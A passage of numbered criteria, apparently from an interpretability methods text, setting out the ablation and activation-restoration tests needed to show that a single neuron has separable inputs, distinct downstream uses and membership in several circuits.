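4. "The neuron has two separable input pathways." Ablation should produce a double dissociation on new samples with independent labels. It should be stronger than for matched random groups and for groups from other neurons, and intermediate samples should not fill the space between the two kinds.
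5. "The pathways are completely separate." Each group of units should produce its response alone, and no other upstream unit should be necessary for both. Two circuits may share an input, so a neuron can fail here and still belong to both of them.
6. "The output has two uses." Ablating the neuron should change different downstream units on A and on B, and the difference should remain when the samples come from similar settings.
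7. "Two circuits share this neuron." The separable inputs and the separate uses have to occur on the same samples. Ablating A's upstream units should remove the neuron's downstream effect on A and spare its effect on B, and restoring the neuron's activation should bring the lost effect back. The reverse should hold for B.
8. "Neurons in this layer commonly belong to several circuits." The whole series of tests has to succeed in a random selection of neurons, much more often than it does when the researcher divides samples from a single cluster in two.
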